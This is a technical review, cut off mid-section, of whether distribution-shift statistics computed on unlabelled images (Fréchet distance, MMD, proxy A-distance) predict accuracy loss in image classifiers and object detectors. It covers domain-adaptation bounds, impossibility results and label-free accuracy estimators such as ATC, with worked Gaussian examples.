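# Whether Distribution Shift Measured on Unlabelled Images Predicts Accuracy Loss in Classifiers and Object Detectors

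## The question and the statistics used to answer it

An image model is a trained network that takes pictures as input. Some image models classify whole pictures, some segment them (assign a class to every pixel), and object detectors draw labelled boxes around the objects in them. Developers measure a model's accuracy on a test set of pictures that people have labelled, usually from the same source as the training pictures. In use, the model receives pictures taken with other cameras and in other weather, and usually nobody labels them. Researchers call this change in the pictures distribution shift. Without labels, nobody can count the model's mistakes, so it is hard to know how much accuracy the model loses.

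Images can change with little effect on a detector's accuracy, and a dirty car camera lens is a simple example. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a driving dataset with simulated lens faults, describes how mud splashes, dust and road debris build up on the lens and gradually cover parts of the view. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) laid 36 pictures of lens dirt over labelled street scenes from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and reran six detectors of that period. One of them, FastBox, scored 86.6% on the clean scenes, where 100% is perfect. Most of the dirt overlays barely lowered its score, which ranged from 78% to 87% and averaged 86%. Five overlays of raindrops on the lens did far more harm, with scores ranging from 38% to 87% and averaging 71%.

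Knowing that the lens is dirty helps an engineer only a little. *SoilingNet* (2019), an early system for detecting soiled car cameras, argues against the crudest response, switching off every vision algorithm at the first sign of soiling, because parts of the picture may still be clean enough to use. A better response needs an estimate of how much accuracy has been lost. The problem is practical. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone. In the crashes behind NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect conditions that impaired its vision, or failed to alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers nine crashes and asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction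 such as fog or glare after it first comes into view.

### From a distance to a loss of accuracy

Anyone can compute, without labels, how far the new pictures lie from the old ones. A shift statistic is a number that measures, from two unlabelled image sets alone, how different their distributions are. Write $S$ for a reference set of old pictures, $T_1, \dots, T_n$ for shifted sets, and $D(S, T_i)$ for the shift statistic. The accuracy drop on each shifted set is

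$$\Delta_i = \text{accuracy}(S) - \text{accuracy}(T_i).$$

To study the relation, experimenters take labelled shifted sets, compute $D$ without using the labels, and use the labels only to compute $\Delta_i$. A collection of labelled image sets in which each set serves as one data point is called a meta-set. Experimenters then test whether a larger $D(S, T_i)$ goes with a larger $\Delta_i$ across many shifted sets, and whether the relation is close enough to estimate the loss on a new unlabelled set.

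A shift statistic has three increasingly demanding uses: detection, ranking and estimation. In *detection*, the statistic separates shifted sets from unshifted ones, which is enough to make an engineer look at the camera. *Ranking* also requires that sets with a larger statistic lose more accuracy, and it would let a fleet operator with two hundred cameras decide which to clean first. *Estimation* gives the loss in percentage points, which the operator needs to decide whether a detector still meets a safety requirement. Because the statistics have their own units, estimation also requires a conversion. For example, a Fréchet distance of 40 can't be converted to a loss in percentage points until someone has fitted a curve on a meta-set. A paper may show only detection, and a good detection result does not show that the statistic can rank sets or estimate their accuracy loss.

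### Covariate, label and concept shift

Whether the statistic can detect a shift depends on what has changed. Let $X$ be an image and $Y$ its correct label, and let $p$ be the old distribution and $q$ the new one. The joint distribution factors as $p(X, Y) = p(Y \mid X)\,p(X)$ or as $p(X \mid Y)\,p(Y)$, and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide that accompanies a software library for checking datasets, illustrates them with camera examples.

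Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same ($p(X) \neq q(X)$ and $p(Y \mid X) = q(Y \mid X)$). An example is a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images and used in heavy fog. Lens dirt is mostly covariate shift too, but heavy dirt fits the definition less well. If mud completely covers a pedestrian, the detector is still scored against the box annotated on the clean image, even though nothing in the dirty image supports that box.

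Under label shift, the classes change in frequency, $p(Y) \neq q(Y)$, but each class looks the same as before, $p(X \mid Y) = q(X \mid Y)$. This changes the distribution of images, so a shift statistic usually changes too, but accuracy need not fall. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of cars and 85% of trucks right. If the mix goes from equal numbers of each to nine cars for every truck, accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, even though the distribution of images has changed considerably.

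Concept shift is a change in the relation between image and correct label, $p(Y \mid X) \neq q(Y \mid X)$. It can happen without any change in the images. DataEval's examples include a new labelling standard and a new vehicle variant that resembles one existing class but belongs in another. If the image distribution stays the same, every statistic that takes only images as input stays at zero, no matter how many predictions have become wrong. Real shifts often combine the three types of shift.

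### Four ways to measure the distance

Most experiments on this question use one of four distances. Each takes two sets of vectors, with one vector per image. The vector may hold raw pixels or features, which are the numbers a neural network produces for an image at one of its inner layers.

**Fréchet distance.** This distance treats both sets as if they were Gaussian clouds and compares their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) gives the usual form:

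$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_p - \mu_q\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_p) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_q) - 2\,\text{Tr}\big[(\Sigma_p \Sigma_q)^{1/2}\big].$$

The first term grows as the centres of the clouds move apart, and the remaining terms grow as the clouds differ in width or orientation. With a single feature, the expression reduces to $(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2 + (\sigma_p - \sigma_q)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Two sets with equal means and covariances are at distance zero even if they differ in other ways. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), uses features from the Inception image classifier. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that Heusel and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to judge the output of image generators, which is a different task from predicting a classifier's errors.

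**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This one starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that scores how similar two images are. In the notation of *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), lightly adapted,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)],$$

where, for this formula only, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the old images and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new ones. In words: take the average similarity within each set, add the two, and subtract twice the average similarity across the sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, a new image resembles an old one as much as old images resemble each other, and the result is zero. For kernels that mathematicians call characteristic, the converse also holds, so that MMD, unlike the Fréchet distance, is zero only for identical distributions. A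 common choice is $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2/\sigma)$. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an experimental comparison of methods for detecting shift, used this kernel with $\sigma$ equal to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The choice matters. With a very large $\sigma$ all images count as nearly identical and the MMD goes to zero; with a very small one each image resembles only itself.

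**Proxy A-distance.** Here a classifier does the measuring. One labels every old image 0 and every new image 1, trains a classifier on part of the pool to tell them apart, and records its error rate $\varepsilon$ on the rest. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the formula, which goes back to Ben-David and colleagues in 2006:

$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

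A classifier that can only guess has an error of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. The labels in this procedure record only which set an image came from, so nobody has to look at the content. The ceiling of 2 is a drawback for predicting accuracy loss, because if light fog already allows perfect separation, dense fog also scores 2. Ganin and colleagues used either a linear classifier or a small neural network, and a more capable classifier reaches the ceiling sooner.

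**Distances between empirical cumulative distribution functions.** These work on one number per image, such as its mean brightness or a single feature. The empirical cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ is the share of images whose value is at most $z$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|.$$

If 20% of the old pictures and 65% of the new ones fall below some brightness level, $Z$ is at least 0.45. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two ranges don't overlap. The Cramér-von Mises statistic sums the squared gaps over all observed values, so small differences along the whole curve add up. The Anderson-Darling statistic gives extra weight to the tails. The Wasserstein distance in one dimension is the area between the curves, and it has no upper limit. Each of these statistics gives one number per feature, so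 with hundreds of features the numbers have to be combined, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. None of them detects changes that are only in how features vary together.

### Where the distance comes from

The same formula gives different numbers depending on the vectors that go into it. Pixels are the most direct choice, but pixel distances react strongly to a small translation or change of exposure that leaves the content unchanged. Features from a separate pretrained network usually follow the content better, but they also reflect that network's sensitivities. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of Fréchet distances on microscope images of tissue, found that the raw distance depends on the feature network as much as on the images, and that values from different networks are not comparable. Some networks responded strongly to a change of scanner or stain and others hardly at all.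 The study proposes dividing each distance by a floor value specific to the network, which removes most of the problem.

An input-only statistic uses pixels or the features of a network other than the model under test. For a fixed procedure, its value depends only on the two image sets. A model-feature statistic uses the internal activations of the model under test, so retraining that model changes the value even if the images stay the same. It still needs no labels, but it measures the images and the model together.

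An input-only statistic, whatever its formula, assigns one number to a shifted set regardless of which model will process it. Yet two models can lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same images. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a mild fault in the correction of chromatic aberration (coloured fringes along edges), FastBox fell from 86.6% to 23.0% and a ResNet50-based detector fell from 87.9% to 56.4%, so FastBox lost about twice as many points. An input-only statistic could correctly predict at most one of these losses, unless someone fitted a separate conversion for each model. A model-feature statistic can differ between the two models, but experiments are needed to show whether it differs in the right direction.

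Output-based signals use the model's predictions or confidences. One example is average confidence, the mean of the model's highest class probability over a set of images. DataEval describes the trade-off between these signals and input-based ones. If a lighting change alters the pixels but leaves the predictions as certain as before, it sets off an input-based alarm but not a confidence-based one. A confidence-based alarm gives no warning when the model is certain and wrong.

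### Measuring the loss and the fit

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. Object detectors need a more elaborate score because they can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence required to keep a box raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, roughly as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes.

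The lenient version of mAP, mAP@0.50, accepts a box with an IoU of at least 0.50, while the stricter mAP@0.50:0.95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), a test of drone detection, severe fog lowered the strict score more than the lenient one because the detectors placed their boxes less accurately as well as missing more targets. The size of the accuracy drop therefore depends on the score used, and its correlation with any shift statistic may too.

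The severity setting of an artificial corruption (such as blur, noise or fog) is not a substitute for measuring either the distribution shift or the accuracy loss. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) ran four recent detectors on corrupted everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The mAP of all four fell steadily as severity rose, but corruptions designed as robustness tests generally lowered it more than distortions meant to imitate ordinary losses of picture quality.

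Four numbers then describe how well a statistic and the accuracy drops agree. Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever a larger statistic always goes with a larger drop, whatever the shape of the curve. The coefficient of determination is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})^2},$$

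where $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the estimated drop and $\bar{\Delta}$ the mean drop. It compares the estimates with the lazy alternative of guessing the mean every time. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in percentage points.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) follows a common procedure of running one classifier on every set in a meta-set, fitting a regression between the label-free quantity and the accuracy, and reporting $R^2$. If the regression is a straight line and $R^2$ is computed on the sets used to fit it, $R^2$ equals $r^2$. On new sets $R^2$ can be much lower, and it is negative if the estimates are worse than guessing the mean accuracy.

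An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. Take five shifted sets and fit the best straight line through them:

| Shift statistic | True drop (points) | Drop estimated by the line | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −6 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| 50 | 40 | 26 | 14 |

The statistic ranks the five sets in the correct order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.75, $R^2$ is 0.57, and the mean absolute error is 8.4 points. The fitted line predicts a gain of 6 points for the mildest set, a serious loss for a set that is nearly fine, and too small a loss for the one set with a large loss. A curve could pass through all five points, but a new set with a statistic of 45 could still lose anywhere from 4 to 40 points.

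### A significant difference can be harmless

Much of the older work on shift only tests whether a shift has occurred. Rabanser and colleagues give good reasons not to treat a tiny p-value from such a test as a measure of harm. They worked mainly with MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), altered the test sets in controlled ways, and recorded how often a statistical test at the 5% level flagged the change. The alterations included noise, rotations, zooms, adversarial changes and the removal of part of one class. Before testing, they reduced each picture to a shorter vector. The class probabilities from a classifier trained on the original data worked best overall, with a detection rate of 79% at 10,000 test pictures.

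A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. When there is a real difference, even a small one, the p-value tends to shrink as the sample grows. With the class-probability method, the test flagged medium-strength rotations, translations and zooms in 30% of trials with 10 images, 67% with 100 and 100% with 10,000. The alterations and their expected effect on the classifier's accuracy were the same at every sample size.

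The clearest case came from MNIST's own unaltered training and test images, which differ even though most users regard them as random draws from one source. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, well below the threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which had been corrected for testing many pixels at once. Rabanser and colleagues' own check still classified the shift as harmless.

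They found the same with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used views from 0° to 175° as the old data and views from 180° to 355° as the new data. The tests detected a clear difference between the halves, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 existing detectors with their own on 14 shifts. Their models are networks for tabular data, though several of the datasets consist of images that a pretrained network had first turned into features. On Adult Income, a census dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift, yet an MMD-based test raised an alarm every time. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 12.4 points and the same test raised an alarm in 68% of cases. Their own method, which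 they built to respond to harm, did better overall but still raised an alarm almost every time on a bank-marketing dataset where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. They count that drop as benign because it is below a cut-off of 4.8 points, which they derived from the sample size, but an operator might well disagree. Because these results are alarm rates, they do not show whether the size of the MMD would have ranked the 14 shifts any better.

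Rabanser and colleagues used labels to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a classifier to separate old pictures from new, obtained true labels for the pictures it most confidently assigned to the new set, and checked the original model's accuracy on them. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are pictures in the sample, so perhaps 10 to 100 for a set of 10,000. Because the check concentrates on the most unusual pictures, it may make the shift look worse than it is. Random sampling avoids that and provides a useful baseline for the label-free methods. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, labelling 100 randomly chosen pictures by hand gives an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

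## Why shifts of equal size can cost different amounts of accuracy

A constructed example, with points in the plane instead of images, shows how two shifts of the same size can have very different effects. Two equally common classes each follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The right class is centred at (2, 0) and the left class at (−2, 0). The classifier answers "right" if a point's first coordinate is positive and "left" if it is negative, and no other rule is more accurate on these distributions. It misclassifies only the 2.3% of points that lie more than two standard deviations from their own centre towards the other class, so its accuracy is 97.7%.

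Suppose every point moves up by 3, the vector (0, 3). The classifier ignores the second coordinate, so accuracy stays at 97.7%. Now suppose every point moves to the right by 3 instead, the vector (3, 0), and keeps its label. The right class, now centred at (5, 0), is almost always classified correctly. The left class now has its centre at (1, 0), on the wrong side of the boundary, and only 15.9% of its points still have a negative first coordinate. With $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, accuracy is

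$$\tfrac12\,[\Phi(5) + \Phi(-1)] \approx \tfrac12\,(1.000 + 0.159) = 57.9\%.$$

The Fréchet distance is 9 for both moves, because the covariances stay the same and the means differ by 3. The squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest mean squared distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other, is also 9. A third change swaps the two labels without moving any points, so all distances are 0, but accuracy is 2.3%.

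| Change | Fréchet distance | MMD² | Proxy A-distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Every point moves up by 3 | 9 | 0.38 | 1.73 | 97.7% |
| Every point moves right by 3 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 57.9% |
| The two labels change places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |

The table uses the kernel $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2/4)$ for the MMD and the best straight line for the proxy A-distance. Both statistics are about twice as large for the harmless move. After the move to the right, the left class lies almost where the right class used to be. This overlap makes the new set look more like the old one, but it also ruins the classifier's accuracy.

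A model-feature statistic works better here. The Fréchet distance computed on only the first coordinate, which is all that the classifier uses, is 0 for the move up and 9 for the move to the right. This is the main reason to expect model-feature statistics to predict accuracy loss better than input-only ones. But they can still be misleading. If the right class moves 3 to the right and the left class moves 3 to the left, the Fréchet distance on the first coordinate is 8.2, although accuracy rises to almost 100%. Exchanging the labels also still gives a distance of 0.

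### An upper bound is not a correlation

Papers that use a distance to predict accuracy often appeal to a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of classifiers, such as all straight lines in the plane, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ from this set on the old distribution $S$ and the new distribution $T$. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the theorem is

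$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is measurable on the old labelled data. The divergence in the middle compares how often two classifiers disagree on the old and on the new inputs, and takes the pair for which the difference is largest:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

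Unlabelled data are enough to estimate this term, because measuring how often two classifiers disagree requires no labels. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$ that any classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. It is small if a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both distributions.

The proof uses the classifier that achieves $\lambda$, called the joint classifier here. On the new data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the one on the old data by at most half the divergence. On the old data, the two disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

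For the Gaussian example, with all straight lines as $\mathcal{H}$, the terms are as follows (the last digits may not add up because of rounding):

| Change | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound on the new error | True new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 3 | 2.3% | 86.6% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| Right by 3 | 2.3% | 43.7% | 30.9% | 76.8% | 42.1% |
| Labels exchanged | 2.3% | 0% | 100% | 102.3% | 97.7% |

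The bound holds in every row, as it must, but it is higher for the harmless move than for the harmful one. Without $\lambda$, the two terms that can be measured without new labels add up to 88.9%, 45.9% and 2.3%, which ranks the three changes in the reverse of the correct order.

The theorem allows this because it limits how high the new error can be without determining its value. The same proof with $S$ and $T$ exchanged shows that the error can't *fall* by more than half the divergence plus $\lambda$. A larger divergence therefore widens the range of possible changes in accuracy in both directions, without making a large loss any more certain. The theorem does show that accuracy can't have changed much if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small. But it concerns one particular divergence, and a small Fréchet distance does not guarantee that this divergence is small.

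The term $\lambda$ contains an error rate on the new data, so nobody can compute it without new labels. The latest theory still includes it. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a version of the bound whose divergence counts only disagreements with the model under test, and shows that a suitable training method can remove the lowest achievable source error from the guarantee. This leaves the divergence, an arbitrarily small remainder and $\lambda$, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

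The hidden term $\lambda$ can be larger when the distance is measured on a network's features instead of its inputs. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues used the theory in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) to train networks whose features don't reveal which set an input came from. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang explain in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) that users of such methods usually assume $\lambda$ is small, but that it may not stay small once the network has transformed the inputs. Features that discard information can bring the two sets together while leaving no classifier that works on both, so a small distance between the features doesn't prove that accuracy will hold.

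### How loose the bound is on real images

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, evaluated the bound as an estimate of target error. They trained ordinary classifiers on one image set and tested them on another, using 12 pairs of digit datasets and 6 pairs of object datasets (photographs from an online shop, a webcam and a better camera). Their estimate added the source error and the divergence and left out $\lambda$. They considered only classifiers with a low source error, to keep the divergence from becoming needlessly large.

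On digits the estimated error missed the true error by 45 percentage points on average, and on objects by 28 points. It was usually too high, and Chuang and colleagues call the divergence "too pessimistic for empirical estimation". The Pearson correlation between estimated and true error was 0.585 across the digit pairs and 0.945 across the object pairs. On objects, then, the estimates were far off but almost linearly related to the true errors, so a fitted conversion might have corrected them. Six pairs from three datasets are not many, however, and the weaker correlation on digits shows that the object result doesn't carry over to every task.

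Chuang and colleagues' own method was much closer. It trains "check models" on the labelled old images and the unlabelled new ones so that the features of both sets look alike. It then searches for the check model that disagrees most with the model under test on the new images, and uses that disagreement rate as the estimated error. The estimates missed by an average of 7.3 points on digits and 3.4 on objects, with correlations of 0.880 and 0.995. A simpler estimate, the source error plus the fall in average confidence, missed by 40.6 and 10.6 points and was mostly too low. The method assumes that the check models do well on the new images. They prove that the error of the estimate is at most the error rate of the worst check model on the new data, but measuring that rate again requires labels.

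Finite samples add to the looseness. The full theorem includes the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled examples in each set, $1-\delta$ is the probability with which the bound holds, and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ (the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way). For straight lines in the plane $d$ is 3. With 10,000 examples and a probability of 95%, the term comes to 0.32, so it alone allows another 32 points of error. Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous, which means too loose to guarantee anything useful. Much of the looseness came from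 the sampling terms. They tightened the bounds considerably with newer techniques, but as a tool for estimating accuracy the bounds remain a poor choice.

### What unlabelled images leave undetermined

A better statistic could fix the looseness, but no statistic can supply information that the inputs don't contain. In the version above, the points that moved to the right by 3 kept their labels, as they would if a faulty sensor added 3 to every reading. The same unlabelled points could also arise with a working sensor, if the points came from other places and the old relation between position and label still held. The classifier would then still be the best possible one, and its accuracy would be 95.8%, although more points would lie close to its boundary. Nobody can tell from the inputs alone whether the accuracy is 95.8% or, as with the faulty sensor, 57.9%.

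Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old distribution of images and labels, and of the new distribution of images, is not generally enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The accuracy is determined only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions made about the shift, leaves a single possible $q(Y \mid X)$, the new relation between image and label. The proof takes two candidate relations that fit everything known but differ on some images. It then constructs a classifier that, on each of those images, picks a label that is less likely under the first candidate than under the second. This classifier has a higher error under the first candidate, but the available data are identical under both. Estimating accuracy for every classifier is therefore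 as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters whose proportions change. The new error follows one formula if the classes have become more or less frequent (label shift) and another if only the inputs have changed (covariate shift), and the data are consistent with both. They state that the two formulas disagree for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error, and the formulas agree for a symmetric classifier such as the one in the example above. Their conclusion still holds, because a method that works in general would need the formulas to agree for all classifiers.

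The result also applies to goals more modest than accuracy. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must contain the true label often enough for every class. They construct two new distributions that share the same inputs and the same old labelled data but require different thresholds for including a class in the set. A method without new labels behaves identically on both, so to be reliable on both it must return unnecessarily large sets on one of them, however much unlabelled data it has. New labels make the problem solvable, and the number needed per class grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error in the threshold. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four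 times as many labels.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that label-free estimates fail in practice. Fog, for example, changes how a pedestrian looks but not the correct label. Han and colleagues say their proposition doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or other assumptions that connect the old data with the new. The proofs show that a method needs some such assumption to guarantee its estimates.

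### Assumptions that make estimation possible

Under covariate shift, each image keeps its old label probabilities, and one can reweight the old labelled examples to imitate the new inputs:

$$\varepsilon_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

An old example gets more weight if inputs like it have become more common. This weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new input occurs somewhere in the old data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the method to cases where only a selected part of the old data has labels.

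The overlap condition is hard to meet with images. The upward move in the Gaussian example satisfies covariate shift exactly, and the two clouds overlap in principle. But the weights are $\exp(3x_2 - 4.5)$, where $x_2$ is the second coordinate, so a few points near the top dominate the average. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the number of labelled examples shrinks by a factor of $e^9$, about 8,100, so ten thousand old examples are about as informative as one new one. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and a set of clear photographs may contain nothing that resembles one taken in dense fog.

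Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even when covariate shift holds, successful learning isn't guaranteed unless the inputs are also similar and some classifier does well on both distributions. They describe pairs of tasks that look the same without labels from the new distribution, where training on reweighted data greatly improves the classifier in one task and makes it much worse in the other. Their theorems concern training a new classifier rather than estimating the accuracy of an existing one, but those labels are missing in both problems.

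Label shift is easier to handle. The classifier's error rate within each class stays the same, so we only need the new class frequencies, which we can work out from its predictions. Take the classifier from the previous section that gets 95% of cars and 85% of trucks right. If it calls 87% of the new pictures cars, the share $\pi$ of cars must satisfy $0.95\pi + 0.15(1-\pi) = 0.87$. This gives $\pi = 0.9$ and an accuracy of 94%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version of this result for populations made up of several groups, each with its own change in class frequencies. For more general families of shift, the answer may again be ambiguous. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different changes within one such family can produce exactly the same inputs.

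Output-based signals avoid the density ratio, but they rely on assumptions too. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which scores each image by either the model's highest class probability or the negative entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when most of the probability is on one class. ATC uses labelled images from the old distribution to set a threshold $t$ so that the share of them scoring below $t$ equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated error on the new images is the share of them that score below $t$. For example, if a classifier has an error of 10% on the old images, $t$ is set so that 10% of them score below it. If 30% of the new images score below $t$, the estimated error is 30%.

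ATC's estimate is right when the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it. Garg and colleagues prove that the two numbers are equal in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less common. They also give a case where ATC overestimates accuracy because the informative feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

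In their experiments the balance often held fairly well. The figures here are for DenseNet classifiers, with entropy scores and with confidences rescaled on old data. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ATC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the differences were 3.9 and 11.9 points. ATC did worse when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties within familiar classes, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On four datasets of this kind its estimates were off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 for familiar varieties.

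A conversion fitted on one kind of shift also transferred imperfectly to another. Garg and colleagues fitted a line to predict accuracy from the fall in average confidence on sets with familiar varieties, then applied it to sets with unfamiliar ones. On one of the four datasets, made up of living things, the fit reduced the average prediction error from 24.3 points to 13.7.

ATC estimates an accuracy of 95.0% for the points that moved to the right. The true accuracy is 95.8% if the old relation between position and label still holds. If a faulty sensor moved the points, the true accuracy is 57.9%, and the estimate is 37 percentage points too high.

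Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error from assuming the wrong one of these two causes when estimating a model's performance. They used customer records from a music streaming service, not images, and estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. When customers really became less active, the estimate from reweighting was off by only 0.01. When a simulated database fault set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. Optimal transport, which matches new records with old ones and carries over their labels, gave an estimate that was off by 0.05 for the fault but 0.41 for the real change.

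Artificial corruptions of images resemble the database fault. The experimenter degrades a labelled picture, so class frequencies stay the same and the label remains known. This excludes label exchange and most other forms of concept shift. It also makes the loss measurable, because anyone who knows which corruption to expect can apply it to old labelled pictures and count the errors. But corruptions only partly satisfy the assumptions. Overlap usually fails, and strong corruption can remove the evidence for the label, as when mud covers a pedestrian. Keeping the labels also doesn't limit the loss, since the move to the right keeps every label and lowers accuracy by 40 points.

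Another reason corruptions tend to produce a high correlation is that experimenters usually apply each one at several levels of severity, and a higher severity tends to increase both the distance and the loss. In the Gaussian example, moves to the right by 1, 2 and 3 have Fréchet distances of 1, 4 and 9 and reduce accuracy by 5.7, 22.7 and 39.8 points, so the Pearson correlation between distance and loss is 0.99. Adding upward moves of the same lengths, which do not reduce accuracy, lowers the correlation to 0.46.

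## Digits and COCO objects: Fréchet distance on transformed image sets

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) mixed several image changes in thousands of random combinations, rather than only varying the severity of one change, and still found a strong correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy. They called the task automatic model evaluation (AutoEval), and their method has since become a common baseline for estimating accuracy without labels.

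### Making thousands of labelled sets

The experiment had two versions, one on digits and one on photographs. The digit classifier was LeNet-5, a small early network, trained on MNIST. The photograph classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to recognise 12 kinds of object from COCO, including aeroplanes, dogs and people.

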